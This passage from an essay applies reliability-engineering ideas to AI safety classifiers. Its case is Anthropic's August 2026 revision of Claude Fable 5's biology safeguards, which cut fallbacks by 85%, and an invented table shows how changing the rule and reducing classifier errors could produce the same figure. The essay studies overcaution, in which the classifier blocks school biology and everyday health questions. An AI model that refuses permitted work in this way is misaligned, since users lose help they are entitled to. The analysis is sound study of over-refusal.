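The profile isn't perfectly stable. Biologists who keep meeting refusals may switch to another company, which would lower the measured rate without any improvement in the classifier. The rate also depends on the users as well as the classifier. A classifier that rarely blocks requests from the general public may be unusable in a virology department. Littlewood and colleagues argue that, strictly, no system has a single reliability figure independent of its environment.

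Classifier error, one of the three causes of a false refusal, is an ordinary reliability failure that retraining can make rarer. Setting a cautious threshold, another cause, is like setting a reactor to shut down at the first sign of trouble, where engineers accept some needless shutdowns to have fewer disasters. Avižienis and colleagues would class the harm from such a trade-off as the result of a deliberate but non-malicious fault.

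A refusal that follows from a broad policy differs from a mistaken one because the classifier has applied the policy correctly. If a classifier refuses 1,000 harmless requests, 600 because the policy restricts the subject and 400 by mistake, perfect accuracy would eliminate only the 400 mistakes. To allow the other 600, the developer has to change the policy or, where researchers and attackers might send identical text, exempt people whose purpose it has verified. Both are access control decisions because they determine who may use the model for what.

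A reliability engineer could object that the rule itself may be the defect. Avižienis and colleagues recognise specification faults, in which a system meets its specification but still fails its users. These faults include requirements stricter than anyone can justify. One of their examples is a planned replacement for the US air traffic control system. Its developers first had to keep total outages below three seconds a year, but a later contract allowed five minutes.

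By that standard, blocking a question about what protein is could count as a failure, even though Anthropic had chosen to block almost all biology. But we can't tell from the measurements whether it was one. Avižienis and colleagues accept that failures can be subjective and may require judgement to identify. Someone has to decide whether the danger justifies three seconds, or a ban on elementary biology. Engineers can then measure how closely the system follows that rule.

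### What the August revision reduced

Anthropic's August 2026 revision of Claude Fable 5's biology safeguards is a useful test of this distinction. Biology-related fallbacks fell by 85%, which could have come from a narrower rule, fewer mistakes in applying it, or a smaller safety margin, and Anthropic describes all three.

The table gives two invented histories with the same published result. Each starts with 1,000 fallbacks at launch and ends with 150.

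| Reason for the fallback | Case A, launch | Case A, August | Case B, launch | Case B, August |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The rule then in force restricted the request | 900 | 100 | 300 | 100 |
| The rule permitted it, but the classifier flagged it | 100 | 50 | 700 | 50 |
| Total | 1,000 | 150 | 1,000 | 150 |

Anthropic mostly changed what it wanted to allow in case A, while in case B it mostly built a better classifier or accepted a smaller margin. The 85% figure is consistent with either case.

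Case A is probably closer to the truth. Anthropic deliberately blocked almost all biology at launch, so it must have intended most fallbacks for school biology and everyday health questions. But it calls them false positives, which makes the revision sound like Anthropic was fixing a defect.

It is also hard to say how much credit belongs to the rule and how much to the classifier. This classifier learned its policy from training data, so rewriting the constitution would have had no effect until Anthropic retrained it, and retraining on the old constitution would have left most biology blocked. The narrower rule is also harder to apply, because the classifier has to tell a medical student's question about a virus from a dual-use one, whereas blocking nearly all biology only requires telling biology from subjects like cooking or tax.

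Anthropic could still estimate the split by having experts label a random sample of the launch fallbacks under both constitutions. Requests that the old constitution restricted and the new one permits would count towards the change of rule. Requests that both permit would count towards errors or the safety margin, and rerunning the old classifier at a higher threshold would help separate those two. The announcement contains no such breakdown. The comparison would be simpler with a classifier such as gpt-oss-safeguard, because developers can change its policy without retraining it.

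The remaining fallbacks for virology, toxicology and molecular design are easier to classify, because Anthropic keeps them on purpose. When a virologist joins its verification programme, Anthropic checks who she is and applies a different rule to her, so she can get the help that Fable 5 otherwise withholds.
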